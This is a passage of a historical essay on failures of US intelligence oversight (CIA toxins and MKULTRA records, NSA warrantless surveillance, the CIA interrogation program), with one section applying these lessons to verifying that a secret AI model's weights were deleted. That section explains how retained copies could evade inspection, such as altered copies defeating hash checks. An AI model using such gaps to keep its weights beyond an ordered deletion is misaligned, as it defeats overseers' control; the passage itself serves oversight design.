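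Nobody checked whether the toxins had been destroyed either. When Church asked Helms who had told him they were gone, Helms replied that he had read about it in the newspapers, "in addition to everything else". The Army had destroyed its own stocks with great publicity, repeating the process three or four times, according to Senator Charles Mathias. No one counted the CIA's stocks, and Gordon had never taken an inventory of the storeroom, which measured about 8 by 10 feet. Helms said in his defense that it was hard to "look for something that you do not expect to find".

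The lack of a check on what the CIA held mattered most. A written order might have stopped Gordon from keeping the toxin. He said it would have, but he had an interest in saying so. A count would have exposed the toxin whether he was confused or defiant. It would have had to start with the CIA's own holdings, because the stock was not on Fort Detrick's list and the president's staff did not know to ask about it. Gordon suggested that the stock would have come to light if the National Security Council had asked the CIA to report what it held.

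### The destroyed drug files and the permanent committees

In January 1973, shortly before Helms left office, Gottlieb's staff thoroughly carried out another spoken order, destroying the files of MKULTRA. Under that program, the CIA had tested LSD and other drugs since 1953, sometimes on people who did not know it. Gottlieb later testified that Helms had told him to destroy the files. In 2005, a CIA official ordered the destruction of interrogation videotapes as another program came under scrutiny.

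On September 16, 1975, Colby testified that the records were destroyed in November 1972 and that a memorandum between Helms and Gottlieb explained why. The next morning Church read out a letter in which Colby corrected the date and said that the CIA knew of no such memorandum. Colby could not rule out that Gottlieb's staff had also destroyed some MKNAOMI papers, because the agency had no list of what they destroyed. Investigators could not establish how many people the CIA had drugged, who most of them were, or what had happened to them.

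Congress was partly responsible for how little it knew. Before 1975, the members who oversaw the CIA sat on committees with many other duties, and Mathias recalled colleagues saying they did not want to be told. The Senate set up Church's committee on January 27, 1975, a month after *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on Americans. The toxins were the subject of its first public hearings, although domestic spying and assassination plots did more to persuade Congress that it needed a permanent overseer. After 15 months of work, the Church Committee (1976) recommended a permanent committee in its final report. The Senate created one on May 19, 1976, by a vote of 72 to 22. The House, which had quarreled over its own inquiry and refused to publish the results, did not create one until July 1977.

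The Senate limited members to eight years on its intelligence committee so they would not grow too close to the agencies, as members of the atomic energy committee had. The limit also forced experienced members out, and the Senate dropped it in 2004. Even when members leave, a permanent committee keeps its files and can continue an inquiry after an election.

In 1977, under a new president and a new CIA director, the agency found about seven boxes of MKULTRA papers that Gottlieb's staff had missed because the budget office had filed them separately. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence held a hearing that August to find out what the papers added to the earlier inquiries. Most were financial records, which identified many of the universities and researchers the CIA had paid but contained little about the experiments or the people subjected to them.

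### Checking that an AI model is gone

A new president who ordered an agency to delete a secret AI model would depend on people like Gordon to carry it out. Engineers who had spent years and a great deal of money training the model might think the order wasteful, and keeping a copy of the weights would be easier than hiding cans of poison.

The agency would first need an inventory of every copy, including those in use, backups, versions saved during training, versions that staff later modified, and any held by contractors or other agencies. Each entry should name the person responsible and include a hash, a short code computed from a file that lets an inspector recognize exact copies of it. Each person named would then need a written order and would have to confirm in writing that they had carried it out. Inspectors from outside the program would have to compare the inventory with the records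 of who had copied or moved the files. The order should also forbid anyone to delete those records or the model's test results. Otherwise the agency could end up unable to say what it had done, as the CIA was with MKULTRA.

Senators knew that someone had added to the CIA's toxin because the weights on the lists did not add up. Copying an AI model, however, takes nothing away from the original, so an inspector would find nothing missing. Changing the copy even slightly also changes its hash, so a search for exact matches would miss it. A team that kept the training data, the code and enough computing power could also train a similar model again, whereas the CIA's scientists expected no further supply of the toxin.

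If, from the start, the agency stored the weights only in encrypted form and kept the keys in a few secure devices, destroying the keys would make every encrypted copy useless, including copies nobody had listed. Any copy made while the weights were decrypted would still work. Running a large model takes powerful chips, so inspectors could also look for unexplained computing, though a busy data center might hide it.

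Inspectors could therefore confirm that the listed copies were gone, but not that no others existed. When Senator Gary Hart asked Colby whether other vaults might hold poisons, Colby also said he could not be absolutely sure. He had found the toxin because the CIA kept asking its employees what they knew, though it did not get a useful answer for about two years. A new government would have to keep asking about a deleted model for at least that long, and protect the people who answered.

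## The NSA surveillance program briefed to a few members of Congress, 2001 to 2015

In 2001, President George W. Bush secretly ordered the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, to collect calls and emails inside the United States without court orders. Congress had created its intelligence committees about 25 years earlier, after the Church inquiry, but most of their members knew nothing about the program until *The New York Times* revealed part of it in December 2005. Another part, the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, continued until November 2015, almost seven years into Barack Obama's presidency.

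### What Bush authorized

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 normally requires the government to get an order from a special court before it wiretaps people in the United States for intelligence purposes. The chief justice chooses the court's judges from sitting federal judges. The judges work in secret, and at that time they normally heard only from the government.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney, who had been defense secretary during the A-12 affair, asked whether the NSA could do more. NSA director Michael Hayden answered that it could do nothing more under existing law, then described what it could do with new powers. Cheney's lawyer, David Addington, drafted an order, and President Bush signed it on October 4. This account comes from a joint report by five agencies' Offices of Inspectors General (2009). The government partly declassified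 the report in April 2015 after *The New York Times* sued for it.

The program, code-named STELLAR WIND, collected the content and metadata of phone calls, emails and other Internet messages. Metadata is information about a communication, such as the two telephone numbers and the time and length of a call. The NSA chose targets for content collection individually, and each had to have a link to terrorism. It collected metadata in bulk, then searched it by "contact chaining", which involves listing everyone who had been in touch with a suspect's number and then listing those people's contacts. In August 2006 the NSA estimated that its analysts would see about one in four million of the telephone records it held.

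Bush renewed the order every 30 to 60 days and signed 43 authorizations in all. Each renewal relied on a memorandum about the terrorist threat. The Offices of Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) explains that the CIA analysts who first drafted these memoranda did not know what they were for. The CIA director's chief of staff then added a paragraph from the White House recommending the surveillance. If a draft made too weak a case for renewal, a CIA lawyer asked the analysts for more information about threats. The memoranda did not routinely assess whether the program had helped against earlier threats, so renewing it frequently did little to test its value.

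### Who was allowed to know

The White House decided which legislators, judges and Justice Department lawyers could know about the program. The best figures on how many people were cleared come from a working draft by the NSA Office of the Inspector General, which the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. By January 17, 2007, the NSA had cleared 3,033 people, of whom 1,936 worked for the agency. The totals for Congress and the court seem to include staff, and most members of both bodies learned of the program only after the newspaper revealed it.

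| Group | Access before December 2005 | Total cleared by January 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Four committee leaders in October 2001, about six members by June 2002, eight leaders at a meeting in March 2004 | 60 |
| Surveillance court | The presiding judge, from January 2002, and later one law clerk | 14 |
| Justice Department, outside the FBI | Three officials until May 2003, then a few more | 64 |

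More than 500 people knew of the program by June 2002, but the NSA's inspector general did not. According to the agency's general counsel, Bush would not allow him to be told. Hayden thought it would have been wrong to include him before operations had settled down. The inspector general, who had started the job only that April, suspected that officials had not wanted to clear either a newcomer or the acting official before him. Hayden had to persuade the White House, which agreed in August to let him be told.

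The inspector general's office soon found that some NSA staff had unknowingly broken the terms of Bush's order because Addington refused to let them read it. In February 2003 the office discovered that the NSA had not reported violations to its usual overseers, because none of them was cleared to see such a report. Hayden then reported violations to the president's lawyer and began giving managers letters that explained the rules.

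### Senator Rockefeller's letter

Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia became the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee in January 2003, according to UPI (2005). Talking Points Memo describes a session that July as his first briefing on the program. If that is right, he spent six months in the post without knowing about the program, even though he was one of the few legislators entitled by custom to hear about it. He could not discuss what he heard with his staff or with other senators on the committee.

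On July 17, the day of the briefing, Rockefeller sent Cheney a handwritten letter. The program reminded him of a Pentagon data-mining project that the Senate was moving to defund, according to emptywheel's *Jay Rockefeller's Surveillance Machines* (2010). He wrote that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney". Because he could not consult staff or counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse, these activities", as quoted by CBS News. He kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure rooms. James Risen, who later helped expose the program as a reporter, found no evidence that Cheney replied, according to a passage from his book *State of War* quoted by the digital rights group EFF.

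Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005. The Washington Times (2005) reported that Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, rejected the suggestion that Rockefeller had been powerless. The Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Defends Domestic Spying* quotes Roberts, who had attended the same briefings, as saying that in nearly three years he had "heard no objection from him about this valuable program". Rockefeller answered that he had made his concerns known from the first day. In a statement reposted by the blog Progress Pond, he added that the administration had never given the members it briefed a chance to approve or disapprove the program.

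Hayden told the inspectors general that his briefings lasted as long as anyone had questions and that no legislator had ever suggested stopping the program. He gave or supervised many of the 49 briefings held by January 2007, although only 17 of them took place before the newspaper story. In 2009 he again insisted that senior members of Congress had been "kept well-informed all along the way", according to HuffPost's *Bush's Secret Spy Programs*.

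Rockefeller could object, as Roberts and Hayden said, and his letter did not ask Cheney to end the program. But a senator can block a program's funding only by persuading other senators, and he was not allowed to tell them this one existed. He also had no way to check Hayden's answers. The Congressional Research Service notes that in October 2004 the Senate funded an aide for each member of the intelligence committee. An aide could have helped with this program only if the White House had agreed to give that person access to it.

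The law also gave Rockefeller a good argument for telling the whole committee, because the Gang of Eight rule applies only to covert actions, which do not normally include collecting intelligence. Alfred Cumming, an intelligence specialist at the Congressional Research Service, concluded in January 2006 that if the program was intelligence collection, the limited briefings appeared inconsistent with the law. But a legislator without counsel would have found it hard to make that argument in 2003.

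### How new lawyers found the flaws

For the program's first year and a half, its legal basis depended almost entirely on John Yoo, a lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Attorney General John Ashcroft certified Bush's first order on the day he learned of the program. Four weeks later, Yoo wrote his first opinion on the actual program, arguing that the 1978 act could not restrict the president's power to conduct searches for national security. Yoo's supervisor, Jay Bybee, was not on the access list, so nobody senior in the office reviewed the work. Ashcroft asked the White House to give his deputy, Larry Thompson, access to the program, and it refused.

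Even the lawyers at the NSA could not read the opinion. When the agency's general counsel asked for it, Addington declined but read him a few paragraphs over a secure telephone, according to emptywheel's *Working Thread NSA IG Report* (2013).

Yoo left in May 2003, and the White House chose Patrick Philbin to replace him as Ashcroft's adviser on the program. Philbin noticed that Yoo had assumed the 1978 act did not cover wartime, although one section lets the government wiretap without a court order for only the first 15 days after Congress declares war. Jack Goldsmith became head of the Office of Legal Counsel that October but did not get access to the program until November 17, after Philbin had pressed Addington to grant it. Goldsmith shared Philbin's doubts. In December Goldsmith asked for James Comey, the new deputy attorney general, to be given access too, but the White House did not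 agree until late January 2004.

In early March these officials concluded that Yoo's opinions did not accurately describe all of the NSA's collection. Their main concern was the bulk collection of Internet metadata, for which they could find no legal basis. Ashcroft agreed with them over lunch on March 4, but he fell seriously ill hours later and Comey became acting attorney general. Comey refused to certify the renewal of Bush's order, which was due to expire on March 11.

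On March 10 Cheney called eight congressional leaders to the White House to discuss the impasse, without inviting anyone from the Justice Department. White House counsel Alberto Gonzales recorded a consensus that the program should continue, but Rockefeller, Representative Nancy Pelosi and former senator Tom Daschle later denied that there had been one. That evening Gonzales and Bush's chief of staff, Andrew Card, took the order to Ashcroft's hospital room for him to sign. Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin had arrived first. Ashcroft repeated the legal objections and pointed out that Comey was now in charge.

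The next morning Bush renewed the program with Gonzales's signature in place of the attorney general's. Hayden decided that the NSA would continue it because, according to the NSA Office of the Inspector General, the agency's lawyers thought the program legal, he knew its value, and the legislators he had briefed the day before supported continuing. Those legislators had not heard from the lawyers who believed part of the program was illegal.

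Comey, Goldsmith and FBI director Robert Mueller prepared to resign, and Comey and Mueller took their concerns directly to Bush on March 12. Comey thought Bush had not been fully informed of them. A week later Bush withdrew the authority to collect Internet metadata in bulk, and the NSA stopped on March 26. Goldsmith's new opinion in May upheld the rest of the program on a different theory, that Congress had permitted it by authorizing force against al-Qaeda.

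Turnover improved oversight in this case. Philbin, Goldsmith and Comey had three advantages that Rockefeller lacked. They had no part in the original decision, each could read what a predecessor had written, and they could take their objections to people with the power to act. Those people included a president who would have found it hard to explain why his FBI director had resigned.

### The secret court takes over

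The surveillance court first heard about the program by accident. James Baker, the Justice Department official who handled warrant applications to the court, noticed "strange, unattributed" language in one of them and found out where the information had come from. In January 2002 officials told the presiding judge, Royce Lamberth, about the program but did not ask him to approve it. His successor, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, learned of it that May. The White House let her read but not keep a letter explaining the program's legal theory.

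Until January 2006, no other judge on the court knew about the program. Kollar-Kotelly had Baker remove the program's intelligence from ordinary warrant applications, and required any application that might have contained it to come only to her. She asked unsuccessfully for other judges to share the work. Baker had to tell his lawyers to change their filings without explaining why. He and Kollar-Kotelly were protecting the integrity of ordinary cases, but neither had been asked to rule on the program itself.

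The dispute of March 2004 changed that. On July 14, 2004, Kollar-Kotelly signed an order that let the NSA resume collecting Internet metadata in bulk, with limits on who could search it and why. Within months the government reported that the NSA had broken those limits. Kollar-Kotelly reluctantly renewed the order.

After the newspaper story of December 2005, one telephone company no longer wanted to hand over customers' records voluntarily and preferred a court order, which led the government to seek one. On May 24, 2006, the court approved the bulk collection of telephone records under section 215 of the Patriot Act, which allows orders for business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that all the records were relevant because analysts needed the whole set to find unknown contacts. The records apparently covered nearly all domestic calls, according to the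 Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a University of Michigan archive of court cases. The court renewed the order about every 90 days.

Congress as a whole still could not learn about this. Arlen Specter, the Republican chairman of the committee responsible for the 1978 act, wrote to Cheney that June to protest the program's treatment of Congress and the courts (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2006). At a committee hearing that summer, he complained that the administration would neither confirm nor deny that it was collecting telephone records, a practice a judge had already approved.

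Court orders for the content of calls and emails followed in January 2007, and Bush's last authorization expired on February 1. In July 2008 Congress gave the government broad power to intercept foreigners' communications inside the United States. The same law ordered the inspectors general to investigate the original program, and their investigation produced the fullest account that any overseer had yet received.

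### What Obama inherited

On January 15, 2009, five days before Obama's inauguration, the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been breaking the rules on telephone records since the first order. Analysts were supposed to search the records only for numbers they had good reason to connect with terrorism. The NSA had also been comparing new records each day with an "alert list", and had told the court that every number on the list met this standard. Only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers did, according to court papers that the government declassified in 2013.

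Judge Reggie Walton wrote in March 2009 that the NSA had "frequently and systemically violated" the safeguards. For about six months he required the agency to get the court's permission for each search, except in emergencies. The NSA explained that no single person had fully understood how the system worked, yet judges had relied on the agency's descriptions of it for more than two and a half years. Judges overseeing a classified AI model would face a harder version of this problem, since even its developers may be unable to predict what it will do.

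Obama kept the program, although he could have ended the collection by letting the next order expire. As a senator, he had criticized Bush's warrantless wiretapping, and the violations gave him a reason to stop. In June 2013 he said that he had come in with a "healthy skepticism" about the surveillance programs, and that his team had reviewed them, added safeguards, and judged them useful against terrorism and worth the modest intrusion on privacy.

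Several things made that decision easier. Bush's program had at first bypassed the court, but judges had approved the version Obama inherited. In 2008 he had also voted for the law that authorized much of the other surveillance. The violations could look like a problem that the court had caught and was fixing. The people best able to explain the program had also run it or used it. Mueller stayed at the FBI and General Keith Alexander at the NSA, and John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, had led the center that took over the threat memoranda in 2003.

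Obama probably also weighed the political risk. If he ended the program and an attack followed, opponents would blame him, whereas few people would ever know if he kept it. Strong evidence about the program's results would have changed that calculation, but the inspectors general's report of July 2009 offered little. The CIA had never systematically measured the program's usefulness, and the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that it had generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work. But the report covered the program only up to January 2007, and it recommended monitoring the collection carefully, not ending it.

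Obama also defended selective briefings. In July 2009 his advisers threatened a veto of an intelligence bill that would have given the committees more say over which members the president briefed.

### The briefing paper that many House members never saw

Section 215 was due to expire unless Congress renewed it, which gave the administration a reason to tell more legislators about the bulk collection. In December 2009 the administration sent the intelligence committees a short classified paper describing the telephone and Internet metadata programs and their violations, and asked that all members of Congress have a chance to read it. Early in 2010 both committees invited their colleagues to read it in a secure room.

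Republicans won the House that November, and about ninety new members took their seats in January 2011. The administration sent an updated paper in February. The Senate committee told senators that it was available, but the House committee, under its new chairman, Mike Rogers, did not tell House members. Its staff later said that it had instead held classified briefings open to every member. New members could therefore have heard about the program at a briefing, but they would have had to know that it was worth attending. Congress renewed section 215 on May 26, 2011.

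During the renewal debate, Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government was secretly interpreting the law, but he could not reveal the interpretation. In August 2013 Claire Eagan, a judge on the surveillance court, cited the renewal as a sign that Congress had accepted the government's interpretation. A federal appeals court in New York rejected that reasoning in 2015, because too few legislators had known about the program for their votes to count as approval.

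Wyden and another committee member, Senator Mark Udall, had more success in private. In 2011 they pressed officials for evidence that the bulk collection of Internet metadata worked, and they had the access, staff and time to keep asking. By their account, the officials could not provide that evidence. The administration ended this part of the surveillance program later that year, without a leak, and cited operational reasons.

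### The leak, the privacy board and the 2015 law

At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered that it did not, or "not wittingly". On June 5 *The Guardian* published a court order, leaked by Snowden, that required Verizon to give the NSA its customers' call records every day. Clapper later apologized to the committee for his answer.

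Once the program was public, people who had never been on an access list could examine it. In July, the House came within twelve votes of ending its funding. In December, Clapper declassified the existence of the surveillance Bush had authorized in 2001, according to The Black Vault's *Department of Justice Collection Activities Authorized by President George W. Bush Post-9/11/01*.

The most thorough review came from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent five-member agency with access to classified files, which Congress created in its present form in 2007. The board had no members from early 2008 until August 2012, including most of Obama's first term, because first Bush and then Obama failed to fill it. Its chairman took office only days before Snowden's leak.

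The board reported on January 23, 2014 that it could not find one case involving a threat to the United States in which the telephone records had "made a concrete difference" to the outcome of an investigation. In seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him without them. The board concluded, by three votes to two, that section 215 did not authorize the program and that the government should end it.

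Rachel Brand and Elisabeth Collins Cook, the two dissenters, thought the legal interpretation was reasonable and wanted to keep the program under stricter limits. They fairly objected to judging it only by the plots it uncovered, since it could also be useful in other ways, such as showing quickly that foreign attackers had no accomplices in the United States. Still, after seven years officials could point to very little that they could not have learned by requesting individual records. Whether the program added anything beyond such requests should have been examined much earlier, during Bush's frequent renewals.

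Obama had announced on January 17, six days before the board's report, that he would end the bulk collection in its existing form. But he asked Congress for a replacement, and his administration kept renewing the court orders in the meantime. In May 2015 the appeals court in New York ruled that section 215 had never authorized the collection. Congress passed the USA Freedom Act on June 2, and the NSA stopped collecting the records in bulk on November 29.

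Under the act, telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order to obtain those connected with a specific term, such as a phone number. The act also required the government to publish the court's important opinions, at least in summary. The court had to keep a list of outside experts who could argue against the government in significant cases or explain the technology. Judges could now get the independent advice that Rockefeller had lacked in 2003, but a legislator who received a selective briefing still had no right to it.

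## The CIA interrogation program and the Senate report on it, 2002 to 2017

While the NSA was collecting telephone records, the CIA was running a secret detention and interrogation program that few legislators knew about. Between 2002 and 2008, the CIA held at least 119 people in hidden prisons abroad. It used what it called "enhanced interrogation techniques" on at least 39 of them, including waterboarding, a form of near drowning, and keeping prisoners awake for up to 180 hours. These figures come from the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), for which committee staff reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records. The full study is more than 6,700 pages long and is classified, but the committee published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014.

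### Four years of briefings for a few leaders

On September 17, 2001, President Bush signed a covert action order that let the CIA capture and detain people it considered a serious terrorist threat. The order did not mention interrogation. Because the program was a covert action, Bush had a legal basis for limiting reports to the Gang of Eight, a basis he lacked for the surveillance program. At first the CIA told even fewer people, only the leaders of the two intelligence committees, and only after it had begun using its interrogation techniques.

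In November 2001 James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's operations, assured the Senate committee that it would learn of each person the agency detained. On April 18, 2002, the CIA told the committee that it had "no current plans to develop a detention facility", although it already had one and was holding Abu Zubaydah, its first important prisoner, there. On August 1 the Justice Department approved ten harsh interrogation techniques for use on him. CIA officials considered briefing the committee that month but did not.

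In early September 2002 the CIA briefed Porter Goss, the chairman of the House committee, and Nancy Pelosi, its senior Democrat. Two days later a CIA lawyer edited the draft record of the meeting and cut the statement that those present had "questioned the legality of these techniques if other countries would use them". Jose Rodriguez, the head of the agency's Counterterrorism Center, approved of the result, calling it "short and sweet". Pelosi later accused the CIA of lying to members about waterboarding, and the edited record was a poor basis for settling that dispute.

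The Senate committee's chairman, Bob Graham, and its vice chairman, Richard Shelby, had their first briefing on September 27. Late that year, Graham asked that committee staff be allowed to visit the interrogation sites and question the interrogators. The CIA refused, and its officials discussed by email how to "get off the hook on the cheap". They knew that Graham would leave the committee in January 2003, so they put off the next briefing until he had gone.

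Republicans had won back the Senate that November, and Pat Roberts succeeded Graham as chairman. The CIA briefed Roberts and the committee's two staff directors on February 4, 2003. emptywheel's *Senator Bob Graham* (2010) quotes the CIA's memorandum of the meeting, in which Stanley Moskowitz, the agency's head of congressional affairs, recorded a question about Graham's plan for an independent assessment of the interrogations. Moskowitz discouraged the idea and Roberts dropped it. Graham's request had lasted about two months, and the CIA had defeated it mostly by waiting until he was no longer chairman.

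A later chairman would have had trouble finding out that Graham had ever asked. The CIA's record of his September briefing is one paragraph long, and the committee has no record of its own. According to emptywheel, the agency had still not written up several of its 2003 briefings by July 2004. In 2009 Graham disputed the CIA's list of the sessions he had attended, and emptywheel's *Senator Bob Graham* (2009) reports that no briefing took place on two of the dates. The agency had also wrongly listed Jay Rockefeller, the new vice chairman, as present on February 4.

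Rockefeller had as little success overseeing this program as he had with the NSA's. In remarks that the Senate Intelligence Committee published with its study, he described the briefings as a "box checking exercise" that let the administration say it had informed Congress. He tried and failed to start a full investigation. In 2005 he asked for more than 100 documents that the CIA's inspector general had cited, and the agency refused to provide them.

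The CIA did not brief the rest of the Senate committee until September 6, 2006, the day Bush publicly acknowledged the prisons. By then, 117 of the 119 known detainees had entered the agency's custody. The CIA allowed only two of the committee's staff into that briefing and did not let more staff learn about the program until 2007. In its 2013 response to the study, the CIA blamed the White House for restricting access to the program for so long but admitted that it had been "comfortable" with the decision.

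Government lawyers then treated the briefings as consent, much as a judge later treated the renewal of section 215. In July 2007 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, relying on information from the CIA, wrote that no member of Congress briefed on six of the techniques had called them inappropriate or wanted the program stopped. But according to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Senator John McCain had told the CIA in September 2006 that waterboarding and sleep deprivation were torture. Dianne Feinstein had written to the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, that she could not understand why the agency needed the program, and Russ Feingold had written that he could not support it. In February 2008 Congress voted to limit the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army's field manual, as part of the bill that Bush vetoed in March.

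### Inaccurate information and the CIA's reply

The committee concluded that the CIA had also misinformed the officials who were supposed to supervise it. According to the agency's own records, none of its officers described the specific techniques to Bush until April 2006, after it had used them on 38 of the 39 detainees who underwent them. Bush, however, wrote in his memoirs that he had discussed the techniques with the CIA's director, George Tenet, in 2002 and approved them. John Rizzo, a former acting general counsel of the agency, disputed this in his own memoir. On White House instructions, the secretaries of state and defense were told no details until September 2003. In a July 2003 email, a CIA lawyer reported fears that Secretary of State Colin Powell would "blow his stack" if he found out.

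The CIA's inspector general learned of the program only after a prisoner had died, probably of cold, in November 2002. His May 2004 review had more effect than any briefing to Congress. Jack Goldsmith, who was challenging the legal basis of the surveillance program at the same time, told the CIA that its practice might not match what his office had approved in 2002. Tenet suspended the techniques. The CIA resumed them within months, after Attorney General John Ashcroft endorsed nine and held back only waterboarding for more study. In 2005 Goss, who had heard about the program as a House chairman and now ran the CIA, asked the inspector general to finish his current reviews before opening new ones.

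The study's most disputed findings concern whether the interrogations worked. The committee examined 20 successes that the CIA had often credited to the interrogations and found that all of these claims were wrong in fundamental respects. In some cases, the prisoners' information had nothing to do with the success. In others, the government already had the information, or a prisoner had given it before the harsh treatment began.

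One of these errors began in 2003, when a senior CIA counterterrorism official told the inspector general that the interrogation of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks, had helped lead to the arrest of Saleh al-Marri in the United States. The authorities had arrested al-Marri in December 2001, more than a year before the CIA captured Mohammed. The official corrected the account in an email two days later, but the inspector general's review repeated the mistake. The Justice Department then cited the review in a memorandum on whether the techniques were legal. A new lawyer or legislator who checked the CIA's claim against the inspector general's review would have found it apparently confirmed.

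The CIA conceded this error in its June 2013 response. It accepted that some of its statements had been inaccurate but denied having systematically misled Congress or the executive branch, according to The Black Vault's *CIA Reprocesses Detention Program Record Under FOIA*. It also admitted that it had been "unprepared and lacked core competencies" for running prisons (quoted in Splinter's *CIA response*).

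Six of the committee's seven Republicans rejected much more of the study. In *Minority Views*, Chambliss, Burr and colleagues (2014) argued that Mohammed's information had helped prosecutors convict al-Marri, though it played no part in his arrest, and that the harsh interrogation of Abu Zubaydah had helped the CIA capture another of the September 11 plotters. They noted that Hayden, whom the study criticizes heavily, was the only director who had briefed every member of the oversight committees. They also objected that committee staff had interviewed no CIA officers for the study.

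That last objection has merit, because documents alone are weak evidence of whether officials meant to deceive anyone. The committee did use interviews by the inspector general and the CIA's own historians, but those interviewers had not asked the committee's questions. The missing interviews matter less for establishing what Congress heard and when, because the CIA's emails and memoranda show that fairly well. The CIA also gave the committee, and later the public, a wrong count of its prisoners. It said it had held fewer than 100, but it had never compiled a complete list. Regardless of what the interrogations produced, the committees could not oversee the program without knowing its size.

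### The destroyed tapes

In 2002 the CIA videotaped its interrogations of Abu Zubaydah and another prisoner, Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. The tapes were the only record of the program that did not depend on what an officer chose to write down, but recordings of a 21-hour period that included two waterboarding sessions were missing from the agency's catalog.

In November 2005 Rodriguez, who by then led the CIA's clandestine service, ordered his officers to destroy about 100 tapes. According to Human Rights First's *Senate Report on CIA Torture* (2014), Bush's White House counsel and the director of national intelligence had objected. The CIA had discussed the tapes with Roberts in February 2003, and emptywheel takes the CIA's memorandum of the meeting to mean that he approved of destroying them. But the CIA wrote that memorandum, and Rockefeller was not at the meeting.

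*The New York Times* revealed the destruction of the tapes in December 2007. Democrats had regained control of the Senate that January, so Rockefeller was now chairman and could open the inquiry he had failed to get as vice chairman. During 2008 his staff read thousands of CIA cables about the two men on the tapes. In March 2009 the committee, now chaired by Feinstein, voted 14 to 1 to examine the whole program. It might never have started on the six million pages if Rodriguez had kept the tapes.

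### What Obama ended and what stayed secret

Within days of taking office in January 2009, Obama signed Executive Order 13491, which forbade the CIA to hold prisoners except briefly while moving them elsewhere and limited interrogators to the methods in the Army's field manual. The program had nearly stopped by then. The CIA had last used the techniques in November 2007 and had held nobody since April 2008. Host countries had become unwilling to keep the prisons, and two Supreme Court cases had made the agency's legal position less secure. Feinstein warned that a later president could cancel the order "with the stroke of a pen". In November 2015 Congress wrote the limit on interrogation methods into law, but not the ban on CIA prisons.

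Obama was more cautious about disclosure. In February 2009 his lawyers told a federal appeals court that protecting state secrets required dismissing a lawsuit over the CIA's prisoner transfers, which had also been Bush's position. In April he published four of the Justice Department memos that had approved the techniques. When the Senate published its summary in 2014, the names of the countries that had hosted the prisons were still blacked out.

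The new administration also unintentionally made the Senate's work harder. In August 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder widened a criminal investigation of the tapes to cover the treatment of certain prisoners. CIA officers now risked prosecution for what they might say, and the agency would not compel them to speak to the committee. Soon afterward the Republicans stopped actively participating in the study because they thought it could not succeed without witnesses. Holder closed the investigation in August 2012, less than four months before the committee approved the study by 9 votes to 6. Chambliss and colleagues thought the staff could have used those months for interviews. Feinstein replied in her foreword that by then the research was complete and most of the text had been written.

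### The program Panetta found

Leon Panetta, a former congressman who had never worked for the CIA, became Obama's first CIA director in February 2009. On June 23, CIA officers told him about a counterterrorism program that had existed since shortly after the September 11 attacks and that nobody had reported to Congress. He cancelled it that day and briefed both intelligence committees the next day.

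The government did not say what the program was for. WBUR (2009) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that it was a plan to kill or capture al-Qaeda members, under an order Bush signed in 2001, and that the CIA had spent money on planning and perhaps some training. In 2004 the agency hired the security company Blackwater for part of the work. The Christian Science Monitor's *Reports* cites officials who believed that Blackwater's role was an important reason Panetta canceled the program and told Congress.

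Vice President Cheney told the CIA not to inform Congress about the program, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Officials say Cheney told CIA not to discuss program*. Former officials said later directors did not brief Congress because the program had never developed far enough to deserve it, and one told reporters that Hayden had heard about it only two or three times, 6abc reported. Both explanations could be true, since Cheney's instruction may have kept the program from Congress at first, and later directors may not have looked at it often enough to reconsider.

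Calling the program only a plan is a weak defense, because the duty to inform the committees covers significant activities that have not yet begun, and this program had lasted almost eight years. Feinstein said Congress should have heard about it before it started. According to the Las Vegas Sun, Pete Hoekstra, the senior Republican on the House committee, thought Congress would not have approved it. The same defense would probably have kept the program out of the classified summary of threats and major operations that Bush's staff owed Obama before the inauguration.

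Panetta came from outside the agency and had no part in earlier decisions, which made it easier for him to stop the program and report it at once. But officers who knew about the program had to tell him first, and that took four months. He also ordered an internal inquiry into how the CIA had handled it, according to Democracy Now!'s *Panetta Orders Inquiry into CIA's Handling of Secret Program* (2009).

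### The search of the committee's computers

The Senate staff did their research in a building that the CIA leased, on computers that it supplied, with a separate network drive for their own drafts. On June 2, 2009, before the research began, Feinstein and the vice chairman, Kit Bond, wrote to Panetta that everything the staff produced would belong to the committee even after the review ended. They wanted to make sure that the CIA could not claim or release what the staff wrote.

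Panetta had ordered CIA employees to summarize the documents that the agency was giving the committee. Senate staff found drafts of these summaries, which became known as the Panetta Review, on the computers. Feinstein said that the drafts agreed with the committee's findings and contradicted parts of the CIA's official response. Staff took a printout of part of the review to the Senate, and Feinstein defended them because the CIA had already destroyed the interrogation tapes.

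The CIA owned the building and the computers that the committee's staff used. It suspected that the staff had obtained the documents improperly, and early in 2014 some of its employees searched the committee's side of the network. That July the agency's inspector general concluded that five employees had gained access improperly, and John Brennan, then the CIA's director, apologized to the committee's leaders. A review board that Brennan appointed reached nearly the opposite conclusion in January 2015. VICE News' *GOP Senator Wants to Make Sure the Full CIA Torture Report Never* reports that the board cleared the agency of spying on the staff and accused the staff of stealing the CIA's internal review.

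### Who owned the finished report

On December 10, 2014, the day after publishing the summary, Feinstein sent the full report to Obama and seven other officials. She asked Obama to have the CIA use it in training and in writing future rules. Republicans had won the Senate in November, so she had only a few weeks left as chairman.

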